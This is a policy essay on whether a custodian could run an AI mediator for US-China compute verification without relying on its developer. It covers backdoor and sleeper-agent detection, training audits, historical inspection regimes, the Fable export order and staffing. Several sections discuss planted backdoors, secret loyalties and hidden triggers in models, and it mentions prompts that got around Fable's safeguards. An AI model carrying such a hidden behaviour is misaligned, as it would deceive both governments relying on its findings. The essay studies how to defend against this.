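False alarms would also matter more in diplomacy than in a laboratory. Reese and colleagues found that clean models often pick up accidental shortcuts from their training data, which act much like planted behaviours and set off detectors. If a Chinese detector flagged such a shortcut in the American model, Beijing and the developer could sincerely disagree about whether it was sabotage or an accident.

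### Blocking a behaviour that nobody has found

The custodian could try to remove any hidden behaviour without first finding it. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because some of the behaviour may survive and the methods can harm the model's ordinary performance. But *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a specialised form of retraining that improved removal in the models tested and works without knowing the cue that triggers the behaviour. Retraining would require the developer's permission, and both governments would have to test the changed model again from the beginning.

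An alarm that runs during each session may be more practical. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a probe, a simple statistical test on a model's internal activity, applied to a sleeper agent model. Given a random input that set off the harmful behaviour and a random harmless one, the probe had a more than 99 per cent chance of ranking the triggering input higher, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Building the probe did not require examples of the cue or the harmful behaviour.

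Reese and colleagues tested probes on a wider set of altered models. The median score was 99.3 per cent, but the average for one group of models was 86.5 per cent. A custodian could run a probe inside the sealed machine and have it report only whether it had gone off. An alarm in the disputed run would cancel the finding, and the parties could turn to human assessors.

Switching off the part of the model that recognises the cue may not stop the behaviour the cue triggers. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study of models with one and eight billion parameters, found internal features that identified the cue almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the behaviour. Switching off some other features did suppress the behaviour.

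Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input, which could disrupt a doctored one. Similarly, the custodian might convert every log to a standard format and round the figures. This works only if the custodian knows roughly how much a doctored input could have been altered, and a developer who knew about the rounding could design around it.

### Britain's inspection of Huawei's code

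Britain spent a decade inspecting equipment from a company it did not fully trust. BT, the country's main telephone company, chose the Chinese manufacturer Huawei as a supplier in 2005. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where staff with British security clearance examined its products. Huawei paid for the centre and employed the staff, while GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, supervised their work. A parliamentary committee criticised this arrangement in 2013, and the government set up an oversight board the following year.

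The staff could read Huawei's source code. The board's first three annual reports, from 2015 to 2017, concluded that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. In July 2018 the board said it could give only "limited assurance", partly because Huawei's process for turning source code into finished software was so hard to repeat that the centre could not confirm that the code it had read was the code running in British networks.

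The 2019 report was harsher. It found that one product contained 70 full copies of a common encryption library, in four different versions, some with publicly known flaws. It also found that Huawei had made no material progress on the problems raised a year earlier. But the National Cyber Security Centre, the branch of GCHQ that oversaw the work, did not believe the defects came from interference by the Chinese state.

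In July 2020 the British government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and ordered them to remove what they had by 2027. The immediate cause was an American sanction that cut Huawei off from many chips. Huawei would have had to redesign its products around other parts, and British officials no longer thought they could manage the risk. Another government's sanction had therefore disrupted the inspection regime in Banbury.

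Matching the tested version to the one in use would be easier for a mediating AI than for Huawei's equipment, because the custodian can compare the hash of the weights it tested with the hash of the weights it runs in minutes. Everything else would be harder. The Banbury staff could ask Huawei to explain a line of bad code, but nobody can point to a comparable line in a model's weights. Even with the source code, the staff found carelessness much more easily than they could rule out malice. Britain got only limited assurance about telephone equipment after eight years, so Beijing could hardly expect more from a few months with an American model.

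### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

Arms inspectors have faced a version of this problem. The owner of a nuclear warhead must keep its design secret, and the inspectors must be sure that the owner has not rigged the instrument that measures the warhead. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a solution, the Trilateral Initiative, which would have let the agency monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning how the weapons worked.

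The instrument, behind an "information barrier", measured radiation from a closed container, compared the result with agreed limits and displayed only a red or green light. One light might show whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and another whether it exceeded a set amount. American laboratories demonstrated such a system to Russian officials in 2000, and a Russian laboratory in Sarov later built one with American support. The initiative ended before the IAEA used the method on actual weapons material.

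Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. Their scientists designed and built a simple detector together, and used an early version in a 2009 exercise in Norway with a mock warhead. The British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons, and the Norwegians played the hosts.

Once a detector has been near a warhead, the host cannot let the inspectors take it away, because it may have recorded secrets. The solution was to make several identical copies and choose among them at random. The inspectors take some home and dismantle them, and use one of the others for the measurement. Suppose they dismantle five of ten copies. If the host rigs one copy, there is a 10 per cent chance that the inspectors use it for the measurement and a 50 per cent chance that they find it. Rigging more copies makes success less likely. If the host rigs three, the chance that the inspectors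 find none and then use a rigged one is 5 per cent.

Choosing copies of the weights at random can catch a host who has altered some of them, but it won't reveal a behaviour the developer planted in training, because every copy would contain it. The method is better suited to the custodian's sensors and network recorders, which are simple enough to take apart.

The information barrier is more useful, because the roles can be reversed so that the developer's weights are the secret and a Chinese detector is the instrument. The detector could read the weights inside the sealed facility and report only "nothing found" or "something found". Beijing could then have the weights inspected, which is much stronger than asking questions, without the developer handing them over. American engineers would first have to review the detector's code to check that it did not copy the weights. Beijing might be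 reluctant to show them the code, since a developer who knew how the detector worked could try to defeat it. American detectors could run alongside the Chinese one. In the TrojAI programme, combinations of detectors from different teams did better than combinations from a single team.

### Checking the training itself

A custodian that cannot find out what is in a finished model could ask how the developer made it. The parties could inspect the training data, repeat parts of the training, or watch the whole run.

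Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that checking the training data exposed a secret loyalty better than questioning the finished model did, though the check was less precise when harmful examples made up a smaller share of the data. But a large model may learn from some ten trillion words, and one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 300,000 years to read them all. The parties would have to rely on AI systems to do the reading, and each party would presumably use its own.

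Even if the training data is clean, the developer could have done something else during the run. To check, inspectors could ask the developer to save the weights at regular intervals, then repeat randomly chosen stretches of the run and see whether they get the same result. If a run has 1,000 stretches and the developer cheated in ten, repeating 300 gives about a 97 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten. If the developer cheated in only one, the chance is 30 per cent. Repeating 300 stretches would cost nearly a third as much as the original run, probably tens of millions of dollars for the largest models. Because results vary slightly between machines, inspectors would also have to decide how much difference to allow.

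Goldwasser and colleagues describe a subtler way to plant a backdoor. The developer follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and changes only the random numbers, such as those that set the starting weights. The parties can prevent this by generating the random numbers jointly. Washington and Beijing each choose a number and send the other a cryptographic commitment to it, then reveal both numbers and combine them. The result is random as long as at least one of them chose its number at random.

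A formal proof that the developer had followed the method would make it unnecessary to repeat the training. But Goldwasser and colleagues write that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. They add that this kind of proof suits a company that supplies only computing power, and that the problem is much harder when the company also supplies the expertise. An AI developer chooses the data, the method and how answers are graded. A perfect record of the training would show only that it had carried out those choices, so Beijing would have to examine the choices as well.

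Inspectors who watch a training run can also miss training done outside it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recalls that an older IAEA system concentrated on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. A developer could similarly add a short, undeclared round of training after the inspectors had left. The parties can prevent this by recording the model file's hash when the watched run ends and accepting only that file. Every later update would then have to be watched and hashed too.

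Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Verification for a mediator could perhaps come sooner, because it would cover only one run, at a site the developer is willing to open.

This would also require the developer to reveal its training data, some of which may be private or under licence, along with its code, its settings and its instructions to the people who grade answers. A rival could use these to build a similar model, and the US government would be unlikely to allow this disclosure for a leading system.

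A smaller model would be much easier to agree on. Recognising a training run in a set of logs probably does not require the most capable AI, and a model of a few billion parameters costs far less to train. Its developer would have fewer secrets to lose, and it would fall within the size range that the detectors have been tested on. But it might be worse at spotting a cleverly disguised training run, so Washington might give up some accuracy for a finding that Beijing was more likely to believe.

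### How much of the fourth premise survives

A custodian that holds an existing large American model in sealed form cannot reliably find what the developer built in. Practice cases would reveal most open slants but could not rule out a hidden behaviour, and better questions would not solve the problem if the developer had used a method like the one in Goldwasser and colleagues' proof. Detectors that read the weights inside the sealed facility would help, but nobody can yet estimate how much for models of that size.

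The premise is much more plausible for a small model whose training both governments watched, from the choice of data to the final hash. But a model made this way is close to a joint project. Custody would still protect it from later tampering, though most of Beijing's confidence would come from having watched the training.

If the parties insist on an existing model, an honest custodian could offer Beijing a statement like the one the Huawei board gave London. It could list the tests it had run, say how often each catches a planted behaviour, and give limited assurance about the rest. Beijing might accept that if a finding of "breach" led only to an inspection, but probably not if it triggered sanctions.

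## Running and updating the system without its developer

Suppose the American model has passed every test the custodian could devise, and a sealed copy is running in Switzerland. The fourth premise also requires the custodian to keep it running without the developer, perhaps for years. The custodian will need things it cannot make itself, and most of the suppliers are subject to the American or Chinese government.

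### What the custodian still needs

| Need | Who can supply it | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and firmware | Nvidia and a few other makers, mostly American | The maker, or Washington through export licences |
| Security fixes | The chip maker for its own software, open-source programmers for much of the rest | The maker and its home state, for the maker's software |
| Updated knowledge | Both parties, as documents, or the developer, as a new model | Either party, by withholding approval |
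| Corrections of misbehaviour | The developer, or a custodian with readable weights | The developer and its home state |
| People who understand the model | The developer, or in time universities and the custodian's own staff | The home state, by forbidding them to share what they know |

The custodian can stockpile chips. If the model needs 64 of them and 5 per cent fail each year, about 16 would fail in five years, and a custodian that bought 24 spares at the start would have about a 2 per cent chance of running out. The spares might cost a million dollars. Both governments would have to guard them as closely as the working machines, because replacing a chip gives someone a chance to tamper with the system.

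Firmware, the basic software that controls a chip, is harder to secure. Nvidia's current chips run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so the custodian cannot substitute its own. Confidential computing also depends on Nvidia, because the signature on the statement of which code ran traces back to certificates that Nvidia can revoke. If it did, the chips might keep calculating, but neither government would have good evidence of what they had calculated. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches.

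Washington could also attach conditions to the chips. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study of American AI deals in the Gulf, writes that American licences for chips going to the United Arab Emirates will probably ban Chinese technology and personnel, require auditable logs, and give American inspectors access. Under those terms, the custodian could not let a Chinese engineer near the machines, and Beijing would have no reason to use them. The custodian would need a written exemption before anyone started building.

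A sealed facility needs fewer security fixes than an ordinary data centre because outsiders cannot reach its machines over the internet. It still needs some, because couriers bring in files from both governments, and every published fix reveals a flaw that attackers could exploit through those files. If the custodian stopped installing fixes in March, by September the system would be vulnerable to attacks that any competent intelligence service could look up.

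The mediator's knowledge would go out of date almost immediately. According to Artificial Analysis' page *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI released the model, one of its leading ones, in September with knowledge running only to April 2026. A mediator built on it would have no information about Trump and Xi's agreement to hold a dialogue on AI. Missing facts are the easiest gap to fill, since the two governments can approve a document and add it to the mediator's library. Teaching it a new skill is harder. If Chinese data centres adopted a new chip with unfamiliar logs, the model would need many worked examples, and Beijing would have to supply most of them.

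The custodian depends on the developer most when the mediator misbehaves. Suppose that after a year the assessors notice that the mediator treats routine maintenance pauses at Chinese sites as attempts to hide training. The custodian could add a sentence to the standing instructions, which might work for a fault this easy to describe. Otherwise somebody has to retrain the model, and if the copy is sealed, only the developer can. The parties would then have to choose between keeping a model with a known fault and accepting a retrained one that they must test from the beginning, with the same limits on what inspection can find.

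The custodian may need more than the model's weights to run the system. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report that Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, does not answer certain questions about cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's software passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. A log that mentioned a network intrusion might therefore go to a model nobody had tested. The custodian would need both models and the software that chooses between them, or a version of Fable 5 that does not pass questions to another model.

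### The cost of standing still

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmark results into an index of general ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch later scored GPT-6 Astra at 167. A mediator still running on GPT-5 would therefore have been 17 points behind after 13 months, nearly as far as Claude 3.5 Sonnet was behind GPT-5. OpenAI has since launched GPT-6.2 Astra, and Artificial Analysis now lists its predecessor as deprecated.

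In Epoch's data up to 1 September 2026, the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would reach about 168.6 by the end of November, and Epoch's range for the next leading model is 165 to 175. If the pace held for three years, a mediator that received no updates would fall 42 points behind the best model. That is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and LLaMA-33B, an early 2023 model that few people would now trust with anything important.

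The gap would differ between the two governments. The best Chinese model in Epoch's September data is Moonshot's Kimi K3, with a score of 157. An official in Washington who drafted submissions with GPT-6 Astra would have a 17-point advantage over the frozen mediator, and an official in Beijing using Kimi K3 would have a seven-point advantage. Each government probably also has models that Epoch has not scored.

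Replacing the model more often narrows the gap but gives the developer more opportunities to plant something. Suppose the custodian spends six months testing each new model. If it replaces the model every year, the mediator will be between 7 and 21 points behind, and 14 on average. If it replaces the model every three years, the mediator will be between 7 and 49 points behind, and 28 on average. Over nine years, the custodian would accept nine models from the developer on the yearly schedule and three on the three-year schedule. If each model had an independent 5 per cent chance of hiding something the tests missed, the chance of accepting at least one bad model would be 37 per cent on the yearly schedule and 14 per cent on the three-year schedule.

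### Which tasks need the newest model

An old model is good enough for tasks where people can check its work and nobody is trying to fool it, such as comparing the English and Chinese texts of an agreement. A model from 2025 would detect, as a newer one would, that the American and Chinese texts on the AI dialogue gave different dates for the next exchange. It could also draft a summary of the day's talks for both delegations to correct.

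A newer model would probably suggest better compromises, but using an older one for this does little harm. Negotiators can ignore poor suggestions, and each government can ask its own newer model for ideas.

If Beijing has not disguised anything, finding a training run in the Chinese logs is easier than it looks. A large run leaves a regular pattern, and the assessors can confirm what the model finds. But if Beijing had used its best AI system to break the run into pieces that resembled customers' queries, the mediator would be competing with that system. The mediator's score would then matter only relative to that system's, and the mediator would fall further behind each year.

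An ageing mediator is most vulnerable to manipulation when it accepts free text. A government with a copy of the model, or a similar one, could use a newer system to search for months for the wording that most reliably swayed it. The older the mediator, the more time governments have had to do this. The custodian could reduce the risk by accepting submissions only in fixed formats, but that would make the mediator much less useful in a negotiation.

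*AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, draws on a June 2026 workshop and finds that governments planning their own use of AI often have not worked out which uses need the most advanced models and which can rely on "good enough" ones. Washington and Beijing could settle this for a mediator by testing old and new models on the same practice cases. If GPT-5 and its successors gave the same findings on 500 sets of logs, including some that skilled engineers had tried to disguise, there would be little reason to update the mediator.

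### Laws that follow the developer abroad

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers subject to American jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is stored inside or outside the United States. The act ended a dispute in which Microsoft had argued that American prosecutors' warrant did not reach e-mails it kept in Dublin. In June 2025 a lawyer for Microsoft in France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French consent, though he said this had never happened.

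Since the act depends on who holds the data, custody is a good defence against it. If the custodian owns its machines and the developer has no remote access, the developer has nothing to hand over. The protection disappears if the custodian rents servers from Amazon, or if the developer insists on its ordinary data-retention rules. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. Under such a rule, the developer would hold China's logs for a month, and an American court could order it to produce them.

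China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is vaguer and potentially broader. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work. In 2019 Premier Li Keqiang said that Beijing would never ask Chinese companies to spy on other countries, and lawyers working for Huawei argued that the law did not reach its foreign subsidiaries. A Chinese company that received a request would have little prospect of challenging it in an independent court, whereas Microsoft fought its warrant for more than four years. If the custodian held both a Chinese and an American model, Washington would worry about what this law might make the Chinese developer do before delivery or in a later update.

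Export controls limit what the custodian may receive. The United States applies them to American technology wherever it is, and to many chips that foreign factories make with American tools. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended them to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. China has restricted exports of some algorithms since 2020. In October 2025 it also announced a licence requirement for certain foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths, but it suspended that rule the next month.

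### The order that switched off Fable

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer rather than sort users by nationality. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) adds that the shutdown extended to partners' platforms, including Amazon's.

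Anthropic said that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that somebody had found a way to get around Fable's safeguards with prompts, and it argued that the flaw was minor and that rival models could do the same things. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the warning came from Amazon. The model had passed safeguard tests that the American government helped run in the weeks before the release, but this did not protect it for even a week.

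The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, according to Ghaffary and Eastland, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that the company also promised to tell the government about malicious activity involving its models, and that the department reserved the right to restore the controls. The developer of a mediating AI might have the same duty to report, and officials in Beijing could reasonably wonder whether an unusual Chinese submission would count as malicious.

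The effect of such an order on a mediating AI would depend on the form of custody. If the mediator had been Fable 5 on Anthropic's own servers, it would have stopped that evening, and a Swiss official could not have restarted it. If the custodian had been running a sealed copy and the developer had kept the key, the mediator might have worked until the machines next restarted, when the developer could not lawfully have given a foreign custodian the key. If the two governments and the custodian had held the keys, the machines could have kept running. But the custodian might still have been breaking American law as Washington reads it, and could have faced sanctions like those Washington threatened against Swift.

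In the other cases of 2026, the US government relied more on pressure than on law. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had approved, and said that it did not want this to become the normal process. In March the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* traces this dispute to the company's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued. The case is some evidence that an American developer can refuse its government, and that refusing can harm the company. A developer's managers would know both if officials quietly asked them to adjust a mediator.

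According to the Stanford memo, people abroad took the Fable order mainly as proof that Washington held a "kill switch". The memo adds that many governments do not see the United States as a reliable long-term partner, and that without trust, assurances matter less than mutual leverage.

To limit the effects of bias, the parties might keep an American and a Chinese model in custody and always use the accuser's. This would also provide some of that leverage. If Washington accused Beijing, the American model would judge the case, and the government that could cut off the model's support would be the one that wanted an answer. If Beijing accused Washington, the Chinese model would judge, and Washington would have no direct control over its developer. The agreement could treat an accuser that disabled its own model as having dropped the case. Washington could still interfere if the Chinese model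 ran on American chips, so the custodian would want Chinese chips for it.

### The prosecutor's e-mail

The International Criminal Court's experience shows the risk of depending on a supplier from a hostile state. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, because of its arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The sanctions made it illegal for American companies to provide him with services. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft e-mail account and had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

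Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both versions can be true, because the court could keep its contract after one official lost his account. Published reports do not establish who closed Khan's account or whether Microsoft gave the court a choice.

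In late October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the International Criminal Court would replace its Microsoft office software with openDesk, a set of open-source programs that a German government company coordinates. This was more than eight months after the United States imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. If a custodian's director came under sanctions in the middle of a dispute, the custodian would have to find a new supplier much faster.

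The custodian would also find it harder to replace a mediating AI than a word processor, where staff can move their files to a similar program. A new mediating AI might interpret the same logs differently, so both governments would have to repeat the months of testing that had persuaded them to accept the old one. The custodian could prepare by testing a reserve model from another supplier in advance.

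### Ways to do without the developer

#### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download cannot take them back. The custodian could run such a model indefinitely without needing a secret key from the developer, and both governments could examine it.

Open-weight models are somewhat behind the best closed ones. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 with a score of 157 on Epoch's index. The best closed models had passed that score in March, a little over four months earlier, though Epoch's margin of error allows for a lag of about three to seven months. GPT-6 Astra then widened the gap to about ten points. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) had estimated that open models lagged by more than six months in general and by about three months in certain abilities.

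A four-month lag matters much less to a mediator than the years it might go without updates. The larger drawback of an open model is that the parties can study the mediator in advance. Washington might manage to rehearse its submissions on a sealed American model, while Beijing could not. An open model would let both rehearse, which is fairer but leaves the mediator facing two well-prepared parties. Country of origin also remains a problem, because many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies and the Trump administration would be unlikely to accept one as a mediator. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, an American open-weight model from June 2026, scored only 143, below GPT-5.

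Developers might also stop releasing new open models. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers not to publish weights once the models become dangerous enough. They note that licences can also restrict use, as Meta's does by prohibiting most military applications of its Llama models. A custodian could keep its existing copy but might wait a long time for a better one.

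#### Apertus

Switzerland has a publicly built model, Apertus. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training methods and the means to reconstruct the training data, which includes text in more than a thousand languages.

Neither rival built Apertus, a language model from Swiss universities, and both could check how it was trained. The people who understand it already live in Switzerland, which might be the custodian, so an American export order would not stop them from advising on it. However, the universities trained Apertus on Nvidia chips and would probably need more of them to train a successor.

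Apertus's weakness is its limited ability. Epoch's September table has no score for it, but Llama 3.1-70B, a model of the same size that Meta released in 2024, scored 125. If Apertus is roughly as capable, which is only a guess, it would trail GPT-6 Astra by about 40 points. It would be a poor adviser in a difficult negotiation. With extra training on practice logs, though, it might recognise an undisguised training run quite well, and its smaller version is within the range of sizes on which researchers have tested detectors for hidden behaviours. The parties would give up most of what makes an AI mediator attractive in return for being able to examine how their judge was trained.

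#### A model from several middle powers

Abecassis and colleagues want a group of countries other than the United States and China to build a frontier model together. They argue that none of these "bridge powers" can afford it alone, and that a country relying on American or Chinese systems risks losing access or exposing its data. They estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. However, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

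Training a leading model only for mediation would be enormously expensive. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026, $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028. The 2026 figure is more than twice the IAEA's regular annual budget. But the group would be building the model for its members' own economies, and could lend the custodian a copy at very little extra cost. It could also provide updates and engineers that neither the US nor the Chinese government could withdraw by an order to the developer.

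Such a model would take years to build, and it may never exist. According to the Stanford memo, getting many states to act together would be seriously difficult, and the United States might see an independent alternative as a threat and make separate deals to stop it. China would object for a different reason, since many of the likely members are American allies. The parties would then distrust a committee instead of a single developer, though China might accept a project that included countries such as Brazil or Indonesia.

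#### A binding contract

The custodian could keep the American model and sign a contract that made it expensive for the supplier to cut off access. Chavez describes a partial precedent in Microsoft's 2024 partnership with G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Their binding agreement provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London, and a joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter. The text is not public, but from what the companies have disclosed, its main purpose is to make G42 follow American export rules. A custodian would want a contract that binds the supplier instead.

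In April 2025, Microsoft promised European governments that it would go to court against any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland, which European partners would have the legal right to use if necessary. A mediator's developer could similarly deposit its training code, data and technical notes with a third party, which would release them to the custodian if the developer stopped providing corrections. The American government would have to approve the deposit, and the custodian would need engineers who could use it.

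A penalty on the company would not deter the government. Ghaffary and Eastland put Anthropic's value at $965 billion, so even a billion-dollar penalty would be about 0.1 per cent of the company's value. The penalty would also fall on a company that had no choice, and supply contracts usually excuse a supplier when the law forbids delivery.

The two governments would have to promise not to stop the mediator themselves and back the promise with money in escrow, as was done with Iranian assets at the Bank of England in 1981. If stopping the mediator were worth $5 billion to Washington, and Washington saw a 60 per cent chance that arbitrators would hold it responsible, its deposit would have to exceed about $8.3 billion to deter it. That is slightly more than the entire Iranian escrow in 1981 dollars. Beijing would have to make a comparable deposit for the Chinese model. If either government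 stopped the mediator anyway and forfeited its deposit, the other would receive compensation but no finding, so the custodian should keep a tested open-weight model in reserve.

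## Who staffs the facility

Whichever model the custodian runs, people have to start the machines, replace broken parts and decide what an alarm means. The fifth premise of the argument for custody is that Washington and Beijing both accept those people. In 1960 and 1961, the UN had a bitter dispute over whether international staff could be impartial, which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, denied.

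### Khrushchev's three secretaries

The Congo became independent of Belgium in June 1960. Within weeks its army had mutinied, Belgian troops had intervened and the province of Katanga had broken away. In a one-paragraph mandate, the Security Council authorised the UN Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, to give the Congolese government military help. The government then split into rival camps with different foreign backers. Khrushchev accused Hammarskjöld of siding with the colonial powers against the elected prime minister, Patrice Lumumba.

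According to the United Nations record of his speech on 23 September, Khrushchev proposed abolishing Hammarskjöld's post and replacing him with three people, one each from the Western military alliances, the socialist states and the neutral states. He gave his fullest reasons in a speech on 3 October, recorded in the United Nations' *882nd Plenary Meeting* (1960). He argued that a great deal depended on the conscience of one official, who interpreted and carried out all the decisions of the Assembly and the Council. Finding a better man would not help, he said, because capitalists, communists and neutrals each had their own idea of conscience, and there had never been any saints on earth.

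Khrushchev also applied the argument to his own side. He said a Secretary-General from a socialist country would hold the most progressive ideas, but the West would understandably not trust him. He saw no reason for Moscow to trust a Western candidate either. He also imagined a disarmament agreement backed by an international army, in which one man's moral convictions could decide the fate of millions.

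Critics objected that three heads would paralyse the UN. Khrushchev replied that a decision serving only one bloc was unrealistic anyway, because no bloc could impose it by force any longer and the states that lost out would ignore it. Time magazine was more suspicious of the proposal. According to its article *The Three Horses*, the three had to be unanimous, which would have given Moscow a veto at every step. Khrushchev told President John F. Kennedy in Vienna in 1961 that the proposal was not negotiable.

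### Hammarskjöld's answer

Khrushchev told the columnist Walter Lippmann that there were no neutral men. Hammarskjöld replied soon afterwards in a lecture at Oxford on 30 May 1961, *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (Hammarskjöld, 1961). He warned that if Khrushchev was right, governments would be back in 1919, before the League of Nations had created the first international civil service. An early plan for the League had called for nine national secretaries, each with a national staff. The League's first Secretary-General, Eric Drummond, instead built a staff that answered only to the League.

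The UN Charter adopted the same principle. Under Article 100 (*Chapter XV*), the Secretary-General and the staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence them. Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints the staff, chiefly for "efficiency, competence, and integrity", while also considering the need to recruit from as many parts of the world as possible. In 1945 most member states rejected a proposal to require governments' approval for the appointment of their own citizens.

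Hammarskjöld thought his critics were confusing two meanings of neutrality. The Charter rules out neutrality in the sense of never taking a stand on a political question, because it lets the Council and the Assembly give the Secretary-General political tasks. But he had a duty to be neutral in the sense of keeping national interests and ideologies out of his decisions. He could not escape that duty in the Congo by doing nothing, because the Council's resolution was still in force.

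Hammarskjöld conceded that an official in his position had to use personal judgement, but described ways to limit this. The official should look first to the Charter, the law and earlier decisions, and report to the political bodies as fully as possible. He should also consult governments privately, including through advisory committees whose members hold opposing views. Where personal judgement was still needed, Hammarskjöld compared the official to a judge, who has sympathies but must watch them closely and not act on them. He told a press conference two weeks later that there was no neutral man, but there was "neutral action by the right kind of man".

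Khrushchev's doubt that any official could be neutral also applies to the staff of a mediating AI, since Beijing has as little reason to trust an American engineer's conscience as Moscow had to trust a Westerner's. But his remedy, three representatives who must all agree, would work like the three-key rule, and any one of them could stall the mediator. Hammarskjöld's method suits the facility better, because its staff can have far narrower instructions than he had in the Congo. The agreement could list which sensor readings cancel a session, and an advisory committee with American and Chinese members could rule on anything the list left out.

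Hammarskjöld was accused of bias despite his method. He died in a plane crash in September 1961 while trying to arrange a ceasefire in the Congo. That November the Soviet Union accepted a single successor, U Thant, from neutral Burma.

### Inspectors on loan in Iraq

Hammarskjöld worried about staff on loan from governments, because an official who will soon return to a national career depends on his government for his future. He thought some of them were useful, but that the UN would come under serious strain if they made up more than about a third of its staff.

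The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council set up in 1991 to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, far exceeded that share. It relied mainly on people whom governments lent and paid, according to United Nations (2000), the organisational plan for its successor. Its American deputy head, Charles Duelfer, was himself on loan from the US State Department, as he recalled in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000).

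UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites. Until March 1996, its inspectors drove out from Baghdad to collect the tapes. UNSCOM then began, with Iraq's consent, to send the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in the stations to pick up the Iraqi army's microwave traffic, which had little to do with banned weapons. Gellman relied on government documents and unnamed officials, who said that American intelligence had kept the operation from both of UNSCOM's successive heads, Rolf Ekeus and Richard Butler, but had told Duelfer. The State Department would not comment.

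Ekeus doubted the story about antennas in the relays, because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relays apart and should have noticed anything odd. He may have been right, but if he was wrong, engineers who handled the equipment and had good reason to be suspicious missed the antennas. The right to open a machine may therefore protect Beijing less than it seems to. Gellman's officials also said they had considered how discovery might damage arms control, but thought discovery unlikely enough to take the risk. A government with a chance to copy China's chip logs might make the same calculation.

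A UN panel recommended in 1999 that weapons inspectors in Iraq should be UN employees wherever possible (Arms Control Association, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). That December the Security Council voted 11 to 0 to replace UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining (Disarmament Diplomacy, *A Year After US-UK Bombing of Iraq, Security Council Adopts New Resolution*, 1999). Most of the new staff would work under Article 100 of the UN Charter on UN pay, and the chairman had to approve any expert whom a government supplied free of charge. Iraq's oil exports funded the commission, so it did not depend on Washington for money each year (UNMOVIC, *Basic facts*). However, about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, taking much of its experience with them.

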